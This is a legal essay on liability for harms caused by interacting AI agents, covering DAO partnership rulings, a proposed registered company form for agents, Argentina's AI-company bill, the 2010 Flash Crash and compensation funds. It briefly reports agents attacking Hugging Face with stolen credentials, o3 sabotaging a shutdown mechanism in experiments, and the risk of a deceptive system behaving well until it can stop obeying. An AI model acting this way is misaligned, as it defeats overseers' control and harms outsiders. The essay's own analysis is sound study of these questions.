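Chhabria decided only that Samuels had alleged enough to proceed against three of the firms. Some reports overstated this, including one in The Defiant, which wrote that the firms "were found to have acted as general partners". Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned that even posting in a forum could make someone liable. Another commentator, Van der Heyden, quoted in DL News, called this kind of reaction overblown. The ruling on Robot Ventures supports Van der Heyden, since buying tokens alone was not enough. But Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a wider partnership that included everyone who had voted, or even everyone who held a token.

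Samuels's case was still at an early stage in January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead it for the investors, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. None of these rulings followed a trial. Sarcuni and Samuels only had to show that a partnership was plausible, and no defendant disputed the CFTC's facts.

### Owners who join a platform and owners whose agents meet by chance

AI agents are not legal persons, so a court would have to connect their owners to find an association, whether or not the agents formed a group agent. A court could not find an association in the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had only one owner and an association needs at least two persons.

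Suppose 24 retailers knowingly join a platform called BulkBuy. Each contributes money and an AI agent. The agents buy goods together, sell them under the BulkBuy name and pay the profits into a common fund. The retailers vote on the agents' spending limits and on how to divide the fund. Four large retailers have 20% of the votes each, and 20 small shops have 1% each. One month the agents take $2 million from customers for goods that do not exist.

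BulkBuy would probably qualify as both an association and a partnership, because the retailers agreed to join, share a lawful purpose and a name, and co-own a business for profit. The lack of any human plan to make the false sales would not help them, because the customers can demand refunds for undelivered goods without proving that anyone was careless. Each retailer could owe the full $2 million.

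Using the same platform does not by itself make the users one organisation. If BulkBuy were an ordinary company that rented out agents for a monthly fee, the retailers would resemble the people who traded on the bZx software, who were customers rather than partners. The landlords who used RealPage's software also knew that others used it, but each owned its own buildings and kept its own rent.

Now suppose the 24 retailers have never heard of one another. Their agents meet online, begin to order goods together and make the same false sales. Each owner wants to make money, but the owners are not pursuing that aim together. They have no common fund or name, and they never consented to associate. The rule on unintended partnerships does not apply to them either, because it covers people who go into business together without realising that the law calls this a partnership. These owners did not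 know that they were doing business together.

The customers could argue that the agents agreed on their owners' behalf. Chhabria accepted that a partnership agreement can be implied and can let newcomers join by buying tokens, without each existing partner's approval. But people had designed Lido that way, and the investors had chosen to buy in. A retailer that tells its agent to find cheap stock probably has not authorised it to start a joint business with 23 strangers.

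The answer could change if an owner learns that its agent is sharing revenue with others, but leaves the agent running and keeps the money. Orrick inferred consent partly from the fact that holders could have sold their tokens, and this owner is in a similar position. Even then, a new partner in California is generally not personally liable for debts the partnership took on before they joined.

The three firms in the hospital's case are far from being a partnership. Each keeps its own revenue, and paying another company for a service does not make the two companies co-owners.

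### Whether a small participant should pay for everything

Courts can use this approach without new legislation, which is its main attraction. It also stops people from escaping the law by dissolving their company and handing its business to a crowd. Participants who want limited liability can usually get it by registering a legal entity. If they choose not to, it seems fair that they, rather than their customers, bear the risk.

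That reasoning is convincing for founders and large investors but much less so for a shop with 1% of BulkBuy's votes. If profits and losses are split in proportion to votes, the shop's share of the refunds is $20,000, yet the customers could collect the whole $2 million from it. In a DAO with anonymous token holders, a member who pays the full amount has a right to recover the rest from the others, but that right may be worth very little. All 24 retailers would be exposed to liability on the view Burns accepted in *Sarcuni*, while the test in *Samuels* might cover only the four large ones.

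The narrower test is fairer, but it could discourage participants from overseeing what their group does. Samuels's theory refers to the capacity to participate, but Chhabria relied heavily on what each investor had said or done. Under that approach, a shop that reads the agents' messages and proposes a rule against false sales looks more like a partner than a shop that never logs in. Courts could reduce this problem by asking who had enough votes to change the rules, whether or not they used them. The four large retailers could not then avoid liability by staying passive, and a small shop could propose a safety rule without taking on a $2 million debt.

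## A proposal to register a company for each group of agents

In the DAO cases, judges had to decide after the damage whether scattered participants formed an organisation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes settling this in advance by having AI agents act through a new kind of company, which people own and AI systems run. A victim could sue that company without first working out which agents had formed a group.

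### Why AI agents are hard to count

The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an agent improve the home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends small open-source agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. It is unclear whether the original agent and its copies were one agent or 18, and whether the other models' agents were part of the same group.

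A human has one body, but a single conversation with an AI model can run on chips in several data centres. Two copies of a model start out the same but can then diverge. If one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, they might cooperate or compete. Agents built on different models can share a goal. An agent that runs for years may have its model, instructions and memories replaced one at a time, with no clear point at which it becomes a different agent. Other agents exist for only a few minutes. Researchers can't reliably identify an agent's goals by examining its model, and behaviour is an imperfect guide because two agents can act alike for different reasons.

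How an AI system regards its copies may affect its behavior. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This could mean that some models are less likely to resist a shutdown if a copy survives, although the added wording may simply have made the shutdown sound more important.

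### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to the human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Owners have a reason to make that connection hard to trace, since they can avoid liability if nobody can link an agent to them.

Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the unit itself. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because even a careful owner cannot predict everything an agent will do, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. They compare a law that held only owners liable to one that held Walmart liable for an employee's violence but never the employee. The comparison is imperfect because an employee has money and freedom to lose, while a court can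 take nothing from an agent unless the law lets the agent control property.

The units also have to match the agents' goals. Suppose one of two identical twins always gets the blame for what the other does. The punishment won't deter the guilty twin if he doesn't care about the innocent one. If both are content whenever either succeeds, one can accept the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to penalise them together.

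### How an A-corp would work

The proposed company is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. A person forms one by registering it and disclosing who owns it, and a later sale takes effect only once it is on the public record. Each A-corp has a unique number and can make contracts, sue, be sued, and own property, including money and computing power.

The owner gives a managing agent a secret digital key, which lets it do anything the A-corp may lawfully do. The manager can then issue tokens to other agents, each granting a limited permission such as reading network settings or spending up to $100. Those agents can run on any company's model, because a bank or supplier can check a token without knowing what kind of agent holds it. A single A-corp can therefore represent a group built on several models.

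A public registry stores information for checking these keys and can list what each agent is allowed to do. If an agent tries to spend more than its limit, the transaction fails. Each action also leaves a signed record, which a victim or investigator can use to trace a transaction to the token, then to the A-corp, and then to the human owner.

Anything an agent does with a valid token legally counts as the A-corp's own act, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the agents that manage an A-corp careful, because trusting the wrong agent could lose the A-corp's money and, with it, the computing power the managers need to run. A-corps that choose their agents badly would go broke, leaving mostly those whose agents work towards the same goals. Thick identity would then develop without anyone having to examine the agents' goals directly.

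The Hugging Face attack gives mixed evidence for this prediction. Some of OpenAI's agents signed their messages, but another acted on a peer's unauthorised "GO". Markets may also take years to eliminate badly run A-corps, which could harm people in the meantime.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian cannot choose which company's vehicle hits them, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Their proposal would eventually have the law require agents to use A-corps when they take significant actions involving outsiders. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials, using technology similar to what web browsers use to verify websites. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

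### The hospital's case with three A-corps

Suppose each firm in the hospital's case runs its agent through an A-corp. The order, the delivery booking and the quote would all carry signatures, so the hospital could identify the three A-corps even though it dealt with only one. If the registry had capped the purchasing agent's orders at $200,000, the larger order would have failed.

The proposal could also change who counts as careless. Suppose firm C tested its pricing agent thoroughly, but the agent misread the weight of the goods and quoted far too little. Firm C could currently argue that it took reasonable care. If the law treated the quote as the A-corp's own act, a court could ask whether the A-corp had prepared the quote carefully, just as it might if a human clerk had made the mistake. A business would then gain less by replacing a careless clerk with an equally careless agent. But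 if all three agents acted sensibly, no A-corp would have been careless, and the hospital would still bear the loss.

One A-corp could instead represent all three agents. Firm A's A-corp would issue tokens to the logistics and pricing agents, and their acts would legally count as its own. The hospital would then have a single defendant, and nobody would need to divide the fault. However, firm A has little reason to accept responsibility for agents it does not control when it can buy services from their A-corps instead. With three A-corps, a court would face the same questions about causation and joint liability as before, though with much better records. The hospital might still be unable to recover a purely economic loss from the two A-corps it had no contract with.

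### Groups that nobody planned

If registration were compulsory, most agents that dealt with outsiders would already belong to an A-corp when they met, but the group they formed would not have its own. Customers of the 24 retailers whose agents met by chance would face up to 24 A-corps, none of which represented the whole group.

This is a problem for thick identity, as the example of the twins shows. If agents from several A-corps come to share a goal, the law would still treat them as separate, even though their goal had made them one unit. A judgment against one A-corp would leave the agents in the others free to pursue the goal. They might even move money to an A-corp that nobody is suing, although courts can reverse some such transfers.

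A-corps could, however, make it easier to prove an agreement. Two agents cannot legally conspire or become partners today, but if each acted for a different A-corp, a court might find that the two A-corps, as legal persons, had agreed, and hold both liable for what they did together. This would not help against agents that only react to each other's prices.

The proposal would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI meant its agents to work offline, so it would have had no obvious reason to register them for dealings with outsiders. The agents used stolen credentials belonging to human users, which a check designed for registered agents might not have caught. Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own tests, nobody needed a registry to identify the agents' owner.

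### Whether thinly funded A-corps would protect their owners

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nobody, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. Owners would still be personally liable if they ordered wrongdoing or carelessly created a harmful system.

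Courts could also pierce the corporate veil, disregarding the company and making its owner pay. They may do this when a company has too little capital, when the owner has mixed its money with their own, or when it conceals a fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily with A-corps, because AI systems are opaque and new entities are easy to create. They add that registration and capital costs would discourage people from creating an A-corp for every agent, and that legislators could impose unlimited liability if experience showed a need.

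These safeguards might not be enough for the hospital. Suppose the purchasing A-corp has $50,000, the logistics A-corp $100,000 and the pricing A-corp $30,000. If all three are liable but their owners are not, the hospital recovers at most $180,000 of its $900,000. Joint and several liability would not help, because each A-corp would already have paid everything it had.

An underfunded A-corp also has less incentive to be careful. Suppose a check that costs $20,000 to run would remove a 10% chance of the $900,000 loss. The expected loss is $90,000, so the check is worth running. But an A-corp with $50,000 cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is $5,000, so it would save money by skipping the check.

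Piercing the veil is an uncertain remedy for this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi owner had allegedly divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that thin funding did not by itself make the owner personally liable. A minimum capital requirement that rose with an A-corp's spending limits would protect victims more reliably.

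The proposal could even leave the hospital worse off. The hospital's contract is currently with firm A, so it can claim against all of that firm's assets, but under the proposal its contract might be with an A-corp that has only $50,000. The hospital could insist on a guarantee from firm A before ordering anything, but a patient injured by the agents would have had no such opportunity.

### Ownerless agents and Argentina's plan

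An A-corp needs a human owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers an agent without one, which keeps running after its owner dies because it earns enough to pay for its servers. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. A society could therefore make an agent subject to court sanctions without giving it the right to vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

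The paper's model is maritime law. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Courts could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. This seems workable for an agent with savings. But unlike a ship, an agent's software may be worth nothing to a buyer, and another copy may be running elsewhere.

Argentina is considering a legal form closer to the A-corp. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill would replace a 1972 companies law and also cover DAOs. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

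Press accounts differ on how far the bill would protect owners from liability. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. In August, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) described companies with limited liability and tax breaks. Both accounts could be right if the promoter is fully liable and other investors are not. That arrangement would protect victims better than an ordinary A-corp, provided the promoter had money. Without a financial requirement for promoters, the founders could choose one who owned almost nothing.

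As of the latest reports, the bill had not become law. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators in June there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that committee debate resumed in August and that specialists were divided. In October, Franklin and Rachman's interview with List still described the government as considering the idea.

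### The case against legal standing for AI systems

Many scholars think the law should deal only with the people and companies behind AI systems. Arbel and colleagues cite Jack Balkin, who argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who would leave responsibility with humans and the firms that deploy agents, partly because technical and commercial systems already restrict what agents can do.

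Lynn LoPucki goes further and argues that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny unregistered agents access to markets and computing power. This would pressure a business that needs American customers but would do less to stop a fraud that runs on its own hardware and deals only with its victims.

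Some objections concern the danger of letting AI systems control wealth. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough resources to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would keep those resources where courts could see and confiscate them, and that a system with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to break the rules. They add that voters could tax A-corps if they came to own much of the economy. Confiscation and taxation both assume that governments could still enforce their decisions against very rich A-corps.

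Supporters of legal standing can point out that agents' conduct can already comply with the law or violate it. For this reason, Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls agents de facto subjects of law, whatever their formal status. But a dog can also trespass or bite without being a legal person, and the law usually holds its owner responsible.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them through one's own acts. A newborn, for example, has legal personhood but cannot make a contract. Fourie considers legal agency for an individual AI system controversial and would add it only as a supplement to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers. An A-corp avoids part of this controversy because only the company has legal status,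 not the agents inside it.

Legislators could achieve much of the proposal's benefit without creating a new legal person. They could require every agent to carry a credential that identifies the firm behind it, and leave that firm fully liable. The hospital would have the same records of what each agent did, and could seek compensation from the firms' full assets instead of the $180,000 in their A-corps. An A-corp would mainly help when an agent made a careless mistake despite its owner's precautions, and a rule that treated the agent's mistakes as the firm's own could cover that case too.

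## Losses without an identifiable wrongdoer: the 2010 Flash Crash and common funds

A registry would let victims find the firm behind each agent, but that is of little use if none of the firms did anything wrong. A similar problem arose in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US stock prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Many firms' trading programs contributed. They were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they reacted to one another faster than people could intervene.

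### How one sale led to a crash

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents the findings of a joint investigation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Investors were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the program took no account of price or time.

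High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Once they held about 3,300, they started to sell, and their programs traded the same contracts back and forth. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fund group's program responded to the rising volume by selling more. If volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program would try to sell 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even if there were hardly any new buyers.

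Buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser, reports that orders to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price dropped 5% in five minutes. At 2:45 the exchange's systems paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

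A separate crisis then began in the stock market, where many firms stopped trading because their systems had reached limits on risk or losses, or because they suspected the price data were wrong. With few real buyers left, some sell orders matched placeholder bids of a penny a share, which nobody had expected to be filled. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

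The exchanges and FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, though the SEC later criticised the process as unclear. Many other trades at very low prices stood. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36% at their lowest point, which was not enough for trades in them to be cancelled. An investor who sold at that point shares worth $60,000 before the fall lost $21,600, even though the price rose again within minutes.

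This investor's best claim would be against the fund group. The group had made a sale of the same size before, but that sale took price and time into account and lasted more than five hours, while this one took 20 minutes. Leaving out a price limit on a volatile day was arguably careless. But the investor's loss was purely economic, and it is doubtful that the group owed a duty of care to strangers trading shares in another market.

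Causation would also be difficult to prove. Berman explains that the group's individual sales did not closely match the price falls, because the order affected prices mainly by changing how other programs behaved. CME Group, which runs the futures market, denied that any trading there had caused the fall in share prices. Berman found that high-frequency traders had not directly started the wave of selling, although they sold as prices declined. The firms that withdrew generally had no duty to keep buying near the market price. An ordinary investor could not have assembled the share-trading data, which took a dedicated SEC team three months.

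### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in London. He had placed large orders to sell E-Minis, intending to cancel them before anyone accepted, a practice called spoofing. Other traders and their programs respond as if many people wanted to sell, which can push the price down and let the spoofer buy cheaply. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and agreed to forfeit nearly $13 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement.

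Prosecutors said that Sarao had helped create the imbalance between buyers and sellers before the crash. But spoofing is a crime whether or not it causes a crash, and because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much he had contributed. In their 2010 report, the regulators had not blamed spoofing. Sarao had also switched off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he spoofed on many other days when no crash occurred.

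Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but attribute most of the damage to trading programs so similar that they reinforced each other. The evidence that spoofing triggered the crash is weaker than they suggest, though Sarao may well have been one cause among several. Even if he had been the main cause, $13 million would have covered little of the losses of everyone who sold at the lowest prices.

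### Three liability regimes

Legal scholars Beckers and Teubner argue in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no single rule suits every harm involving AI. They propose vicarious liability for one autonomous system, enterprise liability for people and software that work closely together, and a fund for systems that interact without human involvement.

They illustrate vicarious liability with an investor who lost more than $20 million in one day after relying on an automated trading system. The system's user would be liable for its wrongful decision even if no programmer could have foreseen or explained it. The investor would still have to prove that the decision breached a duty and caused the loss, but could recover purely financial losses. For this to work, courts would need to give software just enough legal capacity to breach its user's duties, which English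 law does not do at present.

To illustrate enterprise liability, Beckers and Teubner imagine journalists who use software to search a huge leak of documents and then accuse an innocent company of wrongdoing. The software worked as programmed, and the journalists checked its results carefully. The company would have to show that the joint decision of the journalists and the software was wrongful and caused the damage, but not who made the mistake. The software's producer would usually pay first, then recover shares from the other participants according to their benefit and control. This resembles market-share liability, but with shares based on influence inside the network instead of sales. It seems harsh on a producer that had no say in what the journalists published, but Beckers and Teubner accept that the victim could sue the news organisation instead if it controlled the work.

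They use the 2010 Flash Crash as their example for the fund. They see little sense in looking for one responsible actor, because the trading programs interacted so quickly. Companies that make or use trading programs would pay a small fee for market access, in proportion to their market share, and a regulator would run the fund and decide on claims. After serious damage, the regulator could also order the firms best able to solve the problem, whether or not they had caused it, to repair the damage or slow their programs down.

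After the 2010 Flash Crash, American regulators approved a system that paused trading in a stock when its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Berman reports that it had paused trading in about a dozen stocks by October 2010. Such pauses may prevent some losses, but unlike a common fund, they do not compensate anyone for the losses that still occur.

A victim could claim from the fund only if the interacting programs had broken a law or a trading rule. Beckers and Teubner include this condition so that the fund does not insure investors against ordinary falls in price. But it could exclude the cases in which victims most need a fund, where every program followed the rules and only the combined result was harmful. In the careful version of the hospital's case, it is hard to say which duty the three agents breached. A legislature could avoid this problem by defining the compensable event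 by its result, such as a trade at a price more than 30% away from the price five minutes earlier.

### Oil spills and compulsory insurance

Beckers and Teubner take as a model the US Superfund, which pays to clean up polluted land, partly through taxes on the oil and chemical industries, but does not generally compensate people for injuries or lost income. The international oil spill funds are a closer match. Under conventions agreed in 1992, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit that rises with the ship's size, and owners of all but the smallest tankers must carry insurance. If the damage exceeds that limit or the owner cannot pay, a fund covers the rest, up to a total of somewhat under $300 million per spill. Some countries have joined a further fund with a higher limit.

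Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the 1992 fund, paying by the tonne. The fund can compensate fishermen and hotels for lost income even if nobody identifies the ship, provided the claimant proves that the oil came from a tanker. A comparable fund for AI could compensate the hospital if the hospital proved that a group of agents had caused its loss, even if it could not prove which agent was to blame.

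A common fund can still run out of money. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, claims far exceeded the compensation limit, and the fund at first paid only 15% of each claimant's loss.

Compulsory insurance works differently because an insurer normally pays only if the person it insures is liable. British drivers must have insurance, and their insurers jointly finance a body that compensates victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. These victims generally still have to show that the driver was at fault. Compulsory insurance on these terms would help the hospital if firm A were careless and insolvent, but not if all three firms had been careful.

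Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further by requiring the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, even if nobody was careless. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. A similar rule could require firm A's insurer to pay the hospital first and then try to recover the money from firms B and C. Insurers could also charge more for agents with poor safeguards, but they may refuse to cover agents that run on the same model, because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

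Other scholars also want compensation that does not depend on finding someone at fault. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose a fund for harm that liability law cannot assign to anyone. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, suggests that social insurance might cover the harm where it is unclear who can control the risk.

### The costs of paying from a fund

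A fund can make firms less careful because they share the cost of each loss with their competitors. Suppose a fund for business agents pays for 20 losses of $900,000 a year, or $18 million in total. A firm with 10% of the market contributes $1.8 million. It could spend $200,000 a year on a check that would prevent one of these losses. The check is worthwhile for society, but it would reduce the firm's contribution by only $90,000, so the firm has a financial reason to skip it.

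The fund could instead charge $300,000 to each of the three firms whose agents took part in a loss. The check would then save the firm $300,000, and the fund would not need to decide who was at fault. This scheme is close to strict liability with equal shares. The fund would need the general levy only when it could not identify a firm or collect from it. It could also pay the victim and then sue any firm it could prove was careless, which would still give firms a reason to take precautions.

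The general levy is harder to set for AI agents than for oil, which is easily measured in tonnes. Market share is a poor guide to risk, since a popular calendar assistant can do less damage than a rarely used trading agent. It would be fairer to base the levy on the value of agents' transactions, with different rates for different industries and regular adjustments as claims come in. The levy would be easiest to collect on an exchange or a shared platform. On the open internet, the fund might have to collect it from model providers or payment companies.

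A victim paid by a fund may never learn what happened, and a careless firm may escape public criticism. Legislators could require an independent investigation after each large loss, as they do for plane crashes, and give investigators the power to demand records from every firm involved. Such an investigation can be useful even if it does not name a culprit. The report on the Flash Crash, for example, explained how the programs had affected each other. Regulators could still fine firms that had broken a rule.

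These remedies work best if the fund supplements liability. The oil spill system has lasted partly because a claimant can start with a known owner who has insurance. For AI agents, a legislature could similarly make the firm that deals with the victim liable up to a limit, require it to carry insurance, and use the fund for losses above that limit and for harm caused by agents that nobody can trace. The hospital would then recover its $900,000 without proving that anyone was careless, if the scheme covered purely economic loss.

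### A mathematical limit on dividing responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon*, from April 2026, presents a theorem on when individuals can no longer bear all the responsibility for a harm. It models a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. The theorem concerns loops of influence that contain at least one person and one agent, such as when a trader changes a program's instructions after seeing its trades and the program adapts to the trader.

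Each agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The model multiplies the two scores, so an agent with 0.9 and 0.8 has a combined autonomy of 0.72. It then looks for a division of responsibility that meets four conditions:

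- only participants who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility
- nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome
- at least one participant has a share above some minimum
- the shares add up to 100%

As agents become more autonomous, everyone in the loop finds it harder to predict the result. The paper argues that if the lowest combined autonomy in the loop is L, there are some outcomes that no participant can foresee with a probability above 1 − L. With n participants, their shares of responsibility can therefore total at most n × (1 − L). When L is greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is less than 100%, and some responsibility is not assigned to anyone.

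The paper applies this to an invented trading system whose smallest loop has three members, which gives a threshold of about 0.667. The lowest combined autonomy is 0.621, so each member can bear up to 37.9% of the responsibility, and full allocation is just possible. If autonomy rises to 0.700, each can bear at most 30%, or 90% together, so $90,000 of a $900,000 loss would have no responsible party. Better audits would not help unless they also made the agents more predictable.

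The theorem applies to fewer cases than its name suggests. It assumes that the pattern of influence is fixed and that the effects of feedback die down until the group settles into a stable state. The Flash Crash may not meet this condition, because for several minutes each round of selling encouraged more. The hospital's case falls outside the theorem because its three agents dealt only with each other, not with any person. The paper's tests used 3,000 artificial groups and checked only that the results were consistent with the model.

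The limit on foresight is also doubtful. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, anyone who knows this can predict it with about 95% confidence, however little they understand about the agents. The paper's proof shows a limit on what a participant can learn from the available information, but it does not properly account for outcomes that were already likely.

Even if a theorem of this kind is sound, a legislature could still assign liability, because it does not have to accept all four conditions. A driver who glances at a phone may have only a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone, but is liable for the whole injury if they do hit someone. Strict product liability can apply without proof that the maker foresaw the harm. Under joint and several liability, each of three firms can owe the full loss, so their potential liabilities add up to 300% of the loss. A fund can collect money from firms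 whose agents had no part in the harm. The paper also states that relaxing its conditions can make full allocation possible, and suggests assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals.

The foresight condition is harder to give up in criminal law, because of the objection to punishing people who are not to blame.
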